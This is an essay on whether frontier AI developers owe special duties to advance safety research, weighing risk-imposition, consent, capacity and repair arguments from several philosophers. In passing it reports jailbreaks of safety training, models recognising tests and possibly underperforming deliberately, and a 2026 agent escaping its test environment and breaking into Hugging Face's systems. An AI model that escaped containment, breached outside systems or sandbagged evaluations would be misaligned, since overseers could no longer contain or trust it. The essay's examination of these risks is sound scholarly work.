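# Whether AI developers have special moral obligations to advance safety methods

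## What the question is and how to judge it

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest current level of capability. These companies are usually called frontier developers. Some people hold that frontier developers have a special moral obligation to advance safety methods, meaning that anyone who builds advanced AI has a greater duty than other people to help find ways to make it safe. The claim belongs to applied ethics, but it also involves an economic dispute about whether competing companies will do this work unprompted or someone has to require it.

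### What developers make, and why known methods fall short

The main product is general-purpose AI, software that can hold a conversation, write computer code or analyse a document without a separate program for each task. Engineers train a neural network to do these things rather than writing out its behaviour line by line. The network is a very large web of simple calculating units, and the strength of each connection is an adjustable number called a weight. During training the network processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce errors in the output. This first stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which surveys the science with the help of over 100 experts. Developers then refine the raw model, add other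 software such as filters and web access, and release it. A leading system built from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Its developers cannot always predict what it will do, and they find out much of it by trying it.

A safety method is a technique for making an AI system behave as intended, or for finding out whether it does. The standard training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the kinds of answer they liked more likely. A common form of testing is red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers and try, for instance, to get the model to give instructions for a crime. Interpretability is the attempt to inspect a model's internal workings, for example by looking for network activity that accompanies deceptive answers.

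All of these help, but none is good enough. Human approval is a flawed stand-in for good behaviour, and models trained on it tend to flatter. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a user who shows a model a haiku with the wrong number of syllables and gets only compliments. Researchers have bypassed safety training by putting a harmful request in the past tense, and one crowd-sourcing effort collected over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Test scores can also mislead. When researchers tuned models to sound warm, errors such as unsafe medical advice rose by 10 to 30 percentage points while benchmark scores hardly changed. Models also now distinguish tests from real use more often, so a clean result may be weak evidence of how they will behave after release. Interpretability still relies on large simplifying assumptions. In mature safety-critical industries, a system often has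 to meet a numerical reliability threshold before use, but Bengio and colleagues conclude that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurance that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour.

Their evidence runs to December 2025, and some of it is encouraging. Developers' own figures for models released between May 2024 and August 2025 show one common type of attack succeeding less often over time, though still at a relatively high rate. So the methods are inadequate, but research can improve them. The question of a duty to advance them arises only because both are true. If the methods were adequate, developers would only have to use them, and if research never improved them, developers' only remaining duty would be to hold back.

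### Special obligations and general duties

A special obligation is a duty that someone has because of what they did, promised, know or are, and that people in general do not have. A general duty is one that everyone has, such as the duty not to harm others or to help when they easily can. If a driver knocks down a cyclist, a passer-by with a phone has a general duty to call an ambulance. The driver has that duty too, but he also has a special obligation because he caused the injuries. Once the ambulance has come, the passer-by may leave, but the driver is still responsible for the cyclist's injuries.

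American law makes the same distinction, though more harshly. Illinois Legal Aid Online, a legal information service, says that a bystander can do nothing, but someone who caused the injury or created the danger must help. Groninger's *No Duty to Rescue* counts innocently caused injury among the exceptions to the American rule, so the driver would have to help even without having been careless.

Companies, like people, can have such obligations. *The Possibility of Special Duties* (Pettit and Goodin, 1986) describes them as duties that fall on agents, "be they individuals or groups", because of their identity, their ties to others or their past conduct. A special duty can be owed to any number of people, since what makes it special is the reason this agent has it. The usual examples, which are duties to friends, children and people to whom one has made a promise, therefore fit AI awkwardly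 only in scale, as a developer may endanger nearly everyone.

Knowledge is the doubtful item in the definition. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations*, you are sitting in a bar and know that someone has poisoned your neighbour's drink. You have a duty to warn her, and perhaps nobody else can. But anyone on the same stool with the same information would have that duty, so it isn't special to you. Your seat and your knowledge only put you in a position to do what everybody owes to everybody. By contrast, if you promised to remind a friend that he has given up alcohol for Lent, your promise gives you a duty that a stranger at the next table doesn't have, even if the stranger is just as well placed to remind him. Similarly, Jeske (2019), in *Notes to Special Obligations*, asks for an account of special relationships that leaves out "mere causal proximity".

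We can test this by imagining someone else in the developer's position, with the same chips, staff and information, and asking whether the whole duty would pass to them. Some of what people call the special duty of AI companies may come from position alone, as in the poisoned drink case, but on a very large scale. This matters in practice because a duty of that kind shrinks when someone better placed turns up, such as a government laboratory with equal access to the models, whereas a duty that comes from having created the danger does not go away so easily.

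Consequentialists, who judge an action by the total good it does, deny that any obligation is fundamentally special. They derive all such duties from a single general one, so for them the question is who can do the most good with the next hour of research. They may still conclude that developers owe a great deal. A reader can therefore judge the question without settling this theoretical dispute, as long as they apply the swap test to each supposed ground for a special obligation.

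### Restraint, application and advancement

"Developers have a duty to make AI safe" can mean that they should hold back, by not training or releasing a system, or by doing so later or more slowly. It can also mean that they should apply known safeguards, such as running standard tests before release and filtering the model's inputs and outputs. Or it can mean that they should advance safety methods by producing new techniques or knowledge. This report is about the last of these duties, which arguments for the other two do not automatically support.

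Comparisons with other professions show the gap between a duty to make a product safe and a duty to advance safety methods. Ethics Unwrapped, a blog at the University of Texas, likens AI designers to architects and engineers, who must protect people from harm. It cites the Ford Pinto, a compact car that Ford rushed to market under heavy competition although it routinely failed rear-end collision tests. That was a serious wrong, but the tests existed and Ford had the results. Ford owed its customers a better car or a later one, and the case gives no reason to think it owed anyone a new science of crash protection. Similarly, a driver who injures a cyclist owes him an ambulance, but nobody would expect the driver to do research in trauma surgery.

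To get from there to a duty to do research, an argument must also assume that no known precaution makes the activity safe enough and that the agent intends to carry on anyway. Someone in that position seems bound either to stop or to find a better precaution. For AI, the evidence above supports the first assumption well. But a company could meet this obligation by stopping, without discovering anything, so the view that the real duty is to stop deserves a serious answer. A company could also meet it by paying someone else to find a better precaution.

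In practice the categories overlap. In adversarial training, for example, developers collect attacks that work and train the model to resist them. Bengio and colleagues describe the result as a cat-and-mouse game, since attackers keep coming up with new ones. Patching a model against last month's attacks applies a known technique, and a company could employ many people to do it while adding very little to what anyone knows. A new algorithm that held up against attacks nobody had yet thought of would be an advance.

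The line between safety work and capability research, which aims to make models able to do more, is similarly unclear. Training on human feedback makes a model less harmful but also more helpful, and so easier to sell. Anyone crediting a developer with safety research has to decide how much of this training to count.

### What companies owe, what they will do, what to enforce

*Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?* (Conn 2017) collects comments on racing and safety. The Harvard psychologist Joshua Greene called cutting corners on safety "really just an act of selfishness". Elon Musk said companies "kind of have to race", because a competitor who races will crush one who does not. Both may be right, since Greene was judging a kind of conduct and Musk was predicting it. Predicting that companies will act this way does not excuse them for doing so.

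The moral question of what a developer owes is separate from the predictive question of what companies will do. People disagree about the second question, and evidence can help settle it. John Havens of the engineers' association IEEE told Conn that firms that take time over safety will build trust and better products, so companies have an incentive to take safety seriously. Bengio and colleagues cautiously take a view closer to Musk's. They write that heavy spending on risk reduction may put a firm at a disadvantage, and that companies may have too little reason to invest in preventing harms because many of those harms fall on third parties.

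Whether institutions should enforce a duty is a separate question from whether developers have it, and the answers can differ in both directions. Evans (2025) observes that under British road law, a driver who caused a crash could seemingly comply with the statute by stopping and leaving his contact details, though few people would say that he had done all he should. Legislators often choose not to enforce moral duties because a breach is hard to prove or a rule would be clumsy, and a duty to do research seems to have both problems. It is easier for an inspector to check whether a filter is running than whether a laboratory tried hard enough to discover something. Conversely, a state might reasonably require safety research from companies that had no special obligation to do it, simply because they are able to.

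The Asilomar AI Principles, an early statement of the idea, left most of these distinctions open. The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, brought together researchers from universities and industry to draw up 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of the participants. The second principle in the published list, *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), is that investment in AI "should be accompanied by funding for research on ensuring its beneficial use", without specifying who should provide it. The ninth gives designers and builders "a responsibility and opportunity" to shape the moral implications of their systems, but does not mention research. Other principles call for teams to cooperate so that nobody cuts corners, and for efforts against risks to be proportionate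 to their expected impact. The claim that builders themselves owe new safety research depends on combining the second and ninth principles, which the list does not do.

### The order of questions

Anyone judging a developer does best to take the questions in sequence, since the earlier answers fix what the later ones are about.

1. **Is there a ground?** The judge looks for something the developer did, promised, knows or is that gives it a duty others lack. Without one, the developer owes only what any equally well-placed party would owe.

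2. **What does the duty demand?** "Do safety research" is so vague that no company could fail at it. The judge has to say which work, how much of it, and who gets to use the results. One gauge of quantity is the safety share, the part of a developer's computing power, staff or budget that goes to safety work. These can give quite different figures for the same company, so each use of the term has to specify which.

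3. **What would competition lead one to expect?** Part of the danger from one developer's speed falls on others, and the developer does not count it. This is the hazard externality. How strongly it pulls against safety work affects how far to trust a company's word where the record is thin.

4. **Has the developer done it?** This is a matter of record, and outsiders see only part of the record, because developers keep much of the relevant information to themselves.

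5. **Does an excuse hold?** The question arises only if there is a shortfall. A frequent excuse is the replaceability argument, the claim that refraining changes nothing because someone else would do the same thing.

6. **Is outside force needed?** Companies have made many voluntary commitments, public undertakings that no court or regulator can enforce as such. An outside obligation is a requirement that a developer cannot drop on its own, set by law, by liability or by a body with power to punish. A shortfall does not by itself make the case for one, since the remedy also has to work and to cost less than the failure it corrects.

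## Does creating the risk create the duty?

The most direct ground for a special obligation is that developers create the danger. A duty of this kind would pass the swap test, because a stranger with the same chips and staff who had put nobody at risk would not have it. Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. Anyone who exposes other people to a serious risk without their consent must justify doing so.
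2. Frontier developers expose other people to a serious risk without their consent.
3. To justify this, they must reduce the risk as far as reasonably possible.
4. Existing safety methods cannot reduce it that far.
5. So frontier developers must produce better methods.

The conclusion does not quite follow, because a developer could also stop exposing people to new risks by ceasing to build. How much that matters depends on how plausible the premises are.

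### Why a risk needs a justification

The first premise is hard to make precise. Killing someone violates her rights, but it is unclear whether exposing her to a one-in-a-million chance of death does too. If it does, nobody may drive a car in her town. If it doesn't, the violation must begin at some higher probability, and a theory that counts the theft of a penny as a violation has no principled way to choose one. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, takes this puzzle from Robert Nozick and argues that none of the standard moral theories solves it. He proposes starting with a prima facie right not to be exposed to risk by others, meaning a right that holds unless something overrides it, and then working out what overrides it.

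Hansson permits exposing someone to a risk only as part of "an equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage". He reaches this rule by revising simpler ones. Professional risk analysts usually accept a risk if the total benefits outweigh it, but then a factory may endanger its neighbours as long as the rest of the country profits enough. If the person at risk must herself gain more than she stands to lose, she can forbid strangers to drive, because their journeys are no use to her. Hansson therefore allows exchanges, in which you accept the danger from my driving and I accept the danger from yours. People also exchange different kinds of risk, as when each of two people lives beside the factory that makes what the other one buys, so he widens the rule to cover a whole social system of risk-taking that works to each person's advantage. He requires the system to be equitable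 because a society could otherwise give all its dangerous work to a lower class whose members were only slightly better off than they would be outside it.

Under Hansson's criterion, a developer must justify endangering each particular person, such as a farmer who has never used a chatbot, and showing that AI will benefit humanity on balance is not enough. Drivers endanger one another about equally, but the farmer poses no comparable danger to the people developing AI. She might gain from medicines that AI helps to discover, but nobody has settled how the gains from AI will reach her. A developer might be able to meet the criterion, but so far it would be relying on promises about distribution that others would have to keep.

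Hansson calls his criterion preliminary. Steigleder complains in *Risk and Rights* that philosophers have only sketched accounts of which risks are compatible with people's rights. McCarthy, in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, holds that some risks are permissible only with consent and others without it, and that at least sometimes the person who imposed a risk must compensate whoever it harms. These writers leave the boundary of permissible risk unsettled, but the first premise needs only the weaker claim that a serious risk calls for some justification to the people who bear it, which is hard to deny.

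### Consent when everyone is exposed

*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) opens with a hypothetical case. You are in a taxi with your two closest relatives when a bridge ahead starts to lift, and the driver asks whether he should try to jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car, so you say no. Häggström, a mathematician, compares the driver with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was then deciding whether to release the model GPT-5.

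Häggström himself points out three differences between the cases. Nobody knows the probability that an AI model will cause disaster. The stakes are far larger in both directions, with eight billion lives at risk and possibly a great deal of good to gain. And the driver asks for his passengers' consent, while Altman has not asked the people he puts at risk. Häggström thinks all three make Altman's obligation to hold back stronger than the driver's. The missing consent supports this most clearly. The larger potential benefit is a reason to go ahead, and the unknown probability might be tiny, so those two differences help his case only if one already thinks that ignorance about an enormous loss is a reason for caution.

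OpenAI released GPT-5 that month and no catastrophe followed, but that is little evidence of whether the decision was right. Hansson imagines an engineer who sends a heavy transport over an unreinforced bridge that has a 50% chance of collapse. She has acted wrongly even if the bridge holds.

Häggström's historical comparison is more directly relevant to research, because in both of its cases the people in charge knew what research was missing and did not wait for it. Before the first nuclear test in July 1945, three physicists examined whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They thought it very unlikely but ended their report by calling further work "highly desirable", and the test went ahead. In 2023, OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 concluded that the model probably could not yet copy itself and gather resources on its own. OpenAI released the model even though the report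 added that understanding the risks more fully would take more research.

On a smaller scale, developers have already exposed outsiders to harm. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, escaped from its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Platformer's *Congress proposes an AI kill switch* (2026) reported that lawmakers soon took an interest. Dan Shipper, quoted in Every's *Agents Find a Way* (2026), disputes the popular view that the agent was scheming. He says OpenAI had trained the model to be unusually persistent, removed its cyber safeguards and asked it to carry out an exploit, so of course it used the control failures it found. He may well be right, and that would matter to anyone designing a remedy, but it doesn't affect the second premise, because another company's experiment harmed Hugging Face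 either way.

Doctors need informed consent from each patient, but if AI developers needed it from everyone they put at risk, each of eight billion people would have a veto. Nobody could carry out any large project under such a rule. Hansson describes the result as "a society of stalemates", in which people could forbid each other's cars and coal fires. Philosophers in the social contract tradition sometimes ask instead what people would agree to under fair conditions. Hansson replies that no single rule for handling risk would win everyone's agreement, because cautious people and gamblers would choose differently.

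Häggström accepts that individual consent fails here and asks instead for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), he calls the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population a reasonable demand. No institution could hold such a vote. Even if one could, a 60% majority would be gambling with the lives of the other 40%, which is what Hansson's right is supposed to protect individuals against. A vote would make the decision more legitimate, but the people who lost it would still have a claim to every reasonable precaution.

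### What the numbers can show

If a new model had a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, the expected death toll in a population of 8 billion would be 8,000, which Häggström calls "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". He then warns against relying on the figure.

One problem is that the expected figure of 8,000 deaths is not a possible outcome, since either nobody dies or everybody does. The case for relying on expected values depends on repetition. In Hansson's example, a region can expect 300 road deaths a year if seat belts are compulsory and 400 if they are optional, so a law requiring them will save about 100 actual people each year. In a single choice between a 0.001 chance of killing 50 people and a 0.1 chance of killing one, the expected deaths are 0.05 and 0.1, but whoever chooses the lower figure cannot know that fewer people will die as a result.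 Governments can often avoid this problem by applying one rule to many decisions, so that good and bad luck even out. Hansson says no collection of decisions is large enough for this to work for nuclear war, and the same must hold for extinction.

Very small probabilities of very large losses cause a separate problem, familiar from Pascal's Wager, the argument that even a slight chance of infinite reward is reason enough to believe in God. On a conservative estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, 10 million billion people might live on Earth in future. Häggström calculates that if we count them, the same one-in-a-million risk comes to 10 billion expected deaths. With Bostrom's larger estimates, which include settling other galaxies, even a probability of 1 in 10<sup>30</sup> can mean trillions of expected deaths. Häggström thinks crossing a street is more likely than that to set off a global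 catastrophe. He gives the figure of 8,000 serious weight but doesn't treat it as proof that the release would be wrong.

To an individual, the same one-in-a-million risk looks modest. Hansson reports that the most commonly proposed limits for ignoring a lethal risk are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000,000, so it would be about low enough to disregard. But those limits suit dangers that kill a few people here and there and leave society intact. Häggström thinks the real risk is far higher, well into double-digit percentages. This is a personal judgement and, as he says, open to dispute.

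A risk that seems tolerable once may not be tolerable when repeated. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that he would accept up to a 2% chance of extinction from AI development, because AI might save humanity from other threats. He calls this number his Faust parameter. Häggström warns against applying it separately to each release. If every release carries an independent 2% risk, the chance of catastrophe over 35 releases is 1 − 0.98<sup>35</sup>, or about 51%. Keeping the total below 2% would require each release to carry a risk of no more than about 0.06%, or 1 in 1,700.

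That calculation depends on the releases being independent. If the 2% comes from doubt about one training method that all the models share, the total risk might stay close to 2% however many models companies release, because the method is either dangerous or it isn't. The risk could also grow with each more capable model, which would make 51% too low. The example is useful mainly as a warning that companies can together produce an unreasonable risk even when each meets a reasonable-looking standard.

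All these calculations also rely on an unverified initial probability. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, describes Castle Bravo, an American thermonuclear test in 1954. Its designers expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15. The fallout seriously irradiated more than a thousand people and caused many deaths, though the exact death toll is disputed. The designers made this error even though they had a far better theory of their bomb than anybody has of a large neural network.

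Because the numbers are so poor, the burden of proof matters a great deal. Häggström says that developers should convincingly demonstrate before release that the risk is small. Hansson uses an example to show why the standard of proof should rise with the stakes. You check a revolver and say you know it is empty, but when someone points it at your head and asks whether he may pull the trigger, you sensibly say no. For AI, a strict demand for proof amounts to a ban for now, since nobody can yet give that assurance. Häggström would welcome this, but someone who would not could still ask developers to publish their reasons for thinking a release is safe enough and to let critics examine them.

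### From precaution to research

The third and fourth premises are ambiguous about how far a company must reduce the risk. If "that far" means as far as is reasonably possible today, a company that runs every known test and installs every known filter has done enough. Existing methods would then be sufficient by definition, and the fourth premise would be false. If "that far" means down to an acceptable level, the fourth premise is plausible. But then the company should wait until the risk is acceptable, and it is unclear why it must do the research itself.

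The argument works better if we ask what is reasonably possible over the whole period in which a company plans to keep exposing people to risk. A developer with billions of dollars and a five-year plan for larger models can change what will be possible in year three. Hansson and Peterson (2001), in *Rights, risks, and residual obligations*, supply the moral principle that when something overrides a person's right against being put at risk, the right persists, and whoever imposes the risk has what they call residual obligations. A company must compensate people, communicate with them, take the right attitude to what it is doing, try to improve, and "search for knowledge". They consider conscientious compliance with these obligations an essential part of what makes the risk acceptable. Peterson and Hansson (2004), in *On the application of rights-based moral theories to siting controversies*,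 apply the same list to companies that build hazardous plants near people's homes.

The example of the driver who owed the cyclist only an ambulance is misleading in one respect, because the driver caused a single accident, while AI developers continue to create risk. Someone who runs a continuing hazard has a continuing duty to learn about it. In AI, this duty may also have to partly replace compensation. A chemical company can pay the people it injures, but nobody could compensate the victims of an extinction, and a far smaller disaster could bankrupt any developer.

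The obligation to "search for knowledge" may not require developers to advance safety methods. A factory owner who measures what comes out of his chimney is searching for knowledge, even if he never invents a new kind of chimney. For AI developers, the obligation most clearly covers finding out how dangerous their own models are. Developing new techniques to make those models safer falls under the obligation to improve, and Hansson and Peterson do not say in their list how much improvement is enough.

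Is it true that existing methods fall short? Besides the failures already described, Häggström finds three faults in the tests that companies run before release:

- No finite set of tests can cover everything that users will try, and people went on discovering new abilities in GPT-4 for months after its release.
- A model that can recognise a test might deliberately underperform, so testers have to assume some of the honesty that they are trying to establish.
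- Staff have to run a model in order to test it, which is already a way of exposing people to it. The Hugging Face break-in, a year after his paper, is a good illustration.

Häggström goes too far in concluding that the procedure is strictly speaking useless, because a test that catches some dangerous models is worth having, and the problem of honesty arises only with models that are able and inclined to deceive. But the fourth premise requires only that the methods leave a serious risk in place, and on the evidence they do.

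### If the methods are not good enough, why not stop?

The premises support a choice between producing better safety methods and not building. Häggström takes the second option and would tell the companies to stop. Since he doubts that they would listen, he also wants fierce regulation in the United States, followed by binding international agreements. Some politicians now agree. According to the newsletter *AI 185 Preference Cascade* (2026), Senator Sanders and Representative Casar have introduced an outright ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

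Developers could avoid the duty to do safety research by not building frontier systems, but those that build them still have that duty. Similarly, a man who keeps a tiger must build a strong cage, even though he could have chosen not to keep the tiger. He must also build the cage before he gets the tiger. If the present risk from AI is unacceptable, a company that continues to impose it is wronging people, even if it also does excellent safety research. Meeting residual obligations is necessary for risk-taking to be permissible, but it is not sufficient.

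A few critics think even perfect safety research would not help. Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, argues that general intelligence itself is dangerous, even in an AI with exactly the goals we wanted. He points out that horseshoe crabs have lasted over 450 million years without much intelligence, while humans already threaten their own survival after about 300,000 years. He derives a duty of caution, but not a duty to abandon AI research. It is hard to see how much this evolutionary comparison applies to software.

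The more serious challenge to stopping is that it may cost lives. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, thinks that comparisons with reckless gambles are misplaced, and that humanity is more like a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligent AI might cure the diseases, including ageing, that kill most of them. Bostrom supposes that people now have 40 years left on average and would have 1,400 if AI reduced everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old. If *x* is the chance that launching the AI kills everyone at once, launching increases life expectancy whenever

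(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97%.

If the assumptions hold, this comes close to meeting Hansson's criterion, because each person at risk can expect to gain. But the result depends almost entirely on those assumptions. If AI adds only 20 years to life, the acceptable risk falls to about 33%, and for someone who would never get the treatment it falls to zero. Bostrom also counts only people who are alive now, and leaves future generations for later work. Heart surgeons ask patients for consent, and Häggström objects that Bostrom never mentions it. Häggström also doubts that many people would accept a 95% chance of death in 2030 in return for a chance of living to 1,000.

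Bostrom's argument still affects the choice between research and stopping. In a fuller version of his model, the danger of a launch declines as safety work advances, and it is often best to wait a few years. He treats the speed of safety progress as given, but developers can influence it. If people die because AI is delayed, and launching it too early also puts lives at risk, faster safety research reduces both harms. The more good someone expects from AI, the less satisfactory stopping looks and the stronger the reason for research. But this reason comes from the benefits of AI, so it applies to anyone who can speed up the research, including governments and universities. By the swap test, it is not special to the companies that created the risk, which weakens the original argument.

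### The duty of repair

Another reply to "then stop", which does not rely on any benefits, is that stopping prevents new dangers but does nothing about existing ones. If a developer closed its training programme tomorrow, people could still be using its models, and rivals would still have the techniques its researchers had published. Similarly, a firm that stops making a solvent still has to deal with the barrels it buried. On this view, developers have a duty to reduce the dangers they have already created, and this duty of repair includes research where known methods are not enough.

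The extent of a company's duty of repair depends on what it has released. A company that runs a model only on its own computers can switch it off, which leaves little to repair. Once it publishes the weights, anyone may have a copy and nobody can recall them. So a company that releases open-weight models may have a heavier duty of repair than a rival that has more powerful models but keeps them under its control. Supporters of open release can answer that it contributes to repair by letting outsiders study the risks, but it is not obvious that this contribution cancels the added duty.

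Responsibility for published knowledge is harder to assign. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, notes that the technical knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and that many organisations share their complete code, data and training methods. Nobody could trace a dangerous system in 2030 to one company's papers, so each contributor's share of responsibility is small, and smaller still if the replaceability argument is sound. Frontier developers still bear some responsibility, but so do university researchers who published similar work, so this part of the duty is not unique to frontier developers.

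The company also does not have to make the repairs itself. It could pay outside researchers and give them its models and records. This may be the only realistic course for a company that has stopped, since it would lose its income and staff.

The danger left behind also limits the duty. Finding better defences against attacks on models already in use would count as repair, but building a more powerful model to study it would not, because that adds to the danger. The reply succeeds within these limits. A developer that stops may still owe some research, but probably much less than one that carries on.

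### If catastrophe is only speculative

Most of the argument so far has assumed that catastrophe is a real possibility. Narayanan and Kapoor think that much of the concern is speculative, by which they mean that we do not know whether the true risk is zero, but further research could tell us. In early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid called YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was either going to hit or not, and further measurements settled the matter. They say nuclear war is different because our uncertainty about it comes from the way events unfold, and more observation is unlikely to remove that uncertainty.

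Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI acts against its developer's or user's intentions with disastrous results, by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss. They argue that organisations give a system important decisions only after it has done well with lesser ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anybody put it in charge of a factory. Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the probabilities that people attach to AI catastrophe. Insurers can estimate the risk of car accidents from past accidents, and poker players can calculate the odds from the cards, but there is no useful set of past cases or precise model for AI catastrophe. The estimates are personal judgements, and they often differ by orders of magnitude.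 This is a fair criticism of both Aaronson's 2% and Häggström's double-digit percentages.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that the distinction is incoherent. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 runs from 16% to 40%, so the supposedly ordinary risk is also a matter of judgement. In both cases, some fact we do not yet know might settle the question. Being very unsure about a risk does not justify acting as if we were sure of safety. The paper gives the example of early March 2020, when some people dismissed a global spread of COVID-19 as unlikely because it depended on unproven assumptions.

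The criticism of the distinction seems right, at least for nuclear war. The comparison with COVID is less fair to Narayanan and Kapoor, who want more funding for research on risks, early-warning systems and a readiness to change course. A later reply, *AI is not normal technology*, challenges them on biological weapons as the most concrete catastrophic risk. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that the danger is real, but think the best defence is to control dangerous materials and equipment, which works whether or not the attacker had help from AI.

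Oddly, their definition supports some duty to do research. If further work could show whether the true risk is zero, whoever may be imposing the risk has a strong reason to do that work. Astronomers are not to blame for an asteroid, but a company that might have launched one would owe everybody a careful look at its path.

If the catastrophic risks turn out to be zero, ordinary harms would still remain, such as bad medical advice, fraud and break-ins like the one at Hugging Face. The argument from imposed risk would still apply, since many of the victims never agreed to anything, but it would support a different mix of duties. Ordinary harms happen often enough for companies to count them and calculate meaningful expected values. Companies can also compensate the victims, and known precautions prevent much of the harm, so the duty to advance safety methods shrinks. Developers would still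 owe research into faults in their own products that known methods do not fix, such as flattery or a test agent's escape. They would also owe outsiders more information, because Narayanan and Kapoor find a "striking dearth of knowledge" about how attackers use AI, and developers can see some of that use.

Developers would no longer have a special duty to do other work. A request for a persuasive email often doesn't reveal whether it is for marketing or phishing, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that training a model differently will solve this problem. They would rely mainly on email filters, browser protections and staff training, most of which other companies handle. They also expect AI to worsen inequality, weaken the free press and concentrate power. They think these harms matter far more than the catastrophic ones, but better safety methods would do little to reduce them.

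## Do knowledge, capacity, profit, profession and promises create the duty?

A developer that denies creating any serious danger might still owe safety research for some other reason. The political philosopher David Miller uses the term "remedial responsibility" for the duty to put a bad situation right, and asks who bears it when several parties could help. According to the Carnegie Council's review of one of his books, the duty sometimes falls on whoever caused the harm, but it can also fall on someone who benefits, who is able to help or who belongs to the victims' community. Miller is writing about people who are already suffering, whereas most of the harm that people fear from AI is in the future. His scheme can probably be extended to future harm, since it would be odd if a party had a duty to repair damage but no duty to prevent it.

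Ability and benefit are the links on Miller's list, besides causing the danger, that most obviously apply to frontier developers. People also appeal to the companies' knowledge, their researchers' profession and the promises the companies have made.

### Capacity

If a child is drowning, the best swimmer on the beach seems to have the strongest duty to go in. Miller (2001), in *Distributing responsibilities*, points out that this principle doesn't separate how effective a rescuer is from how much the rescue burdens him. The best swimmer may be terrified, and then it isn't obvious that he should go rather than a slightly weaker swimmer who would hardly mind. *The Capacity to Aid* (2019), a philosophy blog post about the passage, takes the opposite view, that the burden has nothing to do with capacity. On that view, a bystander in a swimsuit and one in work clothes that the water will ruin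 have equally strong duties to the child.

That is convincing about the clothes because they matter so little next to a child's life. If one bystander would lose a leg in the rescue, we would send the other. A developer's sacrifice falls between these. Safety research takes engineers and chips that would otherwise improve its products, and the developer may fall behind its rivals, so Miller seems right that the size of the sacrifice matters.

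Robert Goodin gives ability a larger role in *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985). On his view, I have a special responsibility to protect your interests if they depend on my actions and choices, and the more I can affect them, the stronger that responsibility is. He thinks this explains even familiar special duties, such as those to friends. If almost everyone's interests now depend on a handful of AI companies, then on this view those companies have a very strong duty to protect them. Goodin adds that when people are vulnerable to a group, its members must organise a joint scheme to protect them. Rival developers would therefore have to do safety work and coordinate it with each other.

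Goodin's kind of responsibility fails the swap test. He could accept this, since he thinks all special duties work that way, but it makes the duty easy to lose. Suppose a man pushes a child off a pier and the best swimmer saves her. Capacity explains why the swimmer had to go in, but it gives the man who pushed her no duty. Brooks similarly objects in *Cosmopolitanism and Distributing Responsibilities* that Miller's theory may excuse states from remedying deprivation that they caused abroad. If the duty rested on capacity alone, AI companies could likewise leave safety research to a better-placed government laboratory and go on building AI.

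For now, the companies are probably better able than others to develop safety methods. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, assume that frontier developers are "best placed to innovate on safety practices" because they employ many of the leading safety researchers, pay much higher salaries than other institutions and can give staff unrestricted access to their models. They add that companies developed many existing methods, citing OpenAI's work on training with human feedback. They use this claim to argue that regulators should set broad principles and let companies find the methods. They would see a stronger case for detailed rules if universities could innovate about as well. They do not say that ability creates a moral duty, and they assume that developers' incentives do not match the public interest.

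AI companies create some of their advantage in safety research themselves. A university cannot study the inside of a model if the developer withholds access, and it has fewer researchers when companies hire them away. Governments could fund more chips and researchers, and companies could give outsiders supervised access to their models. A developer that refuses access has little ground to argue that others should do the research. One that grants access and pays for the work may fulfill most of any duty that arises from its capacity, even if it discovers nothing itself.

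For some kinds of safety research, the companies' lead may already be shrinking. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes an experiment from Anthropic's fellowship programme in which AI models did the research. The experiment covered ten alignment failures, or ways a model departs from what people want of it, such as flattery, deception and leaking private information. For each failure, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each copy read the literature, proposed a training method, spent about 30 minutes training a small open-weight model on a single chip, checked the score and tried again.

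Chen and colleagues scored each method by the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. A method that raised a model from 40% to 85% on a test closed 45 of the 60 missing points, or 75% of the gap. For each failure, they combined the scores from three to five tests using a geometric mean, so a method that left one test unimproved scored zero overall. They disqualified methods that significantly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. They also kept one more test hidden from the AI.

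In its summary of the study, Anthropic reports that the AI closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. On the hidden test, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. The gains also carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

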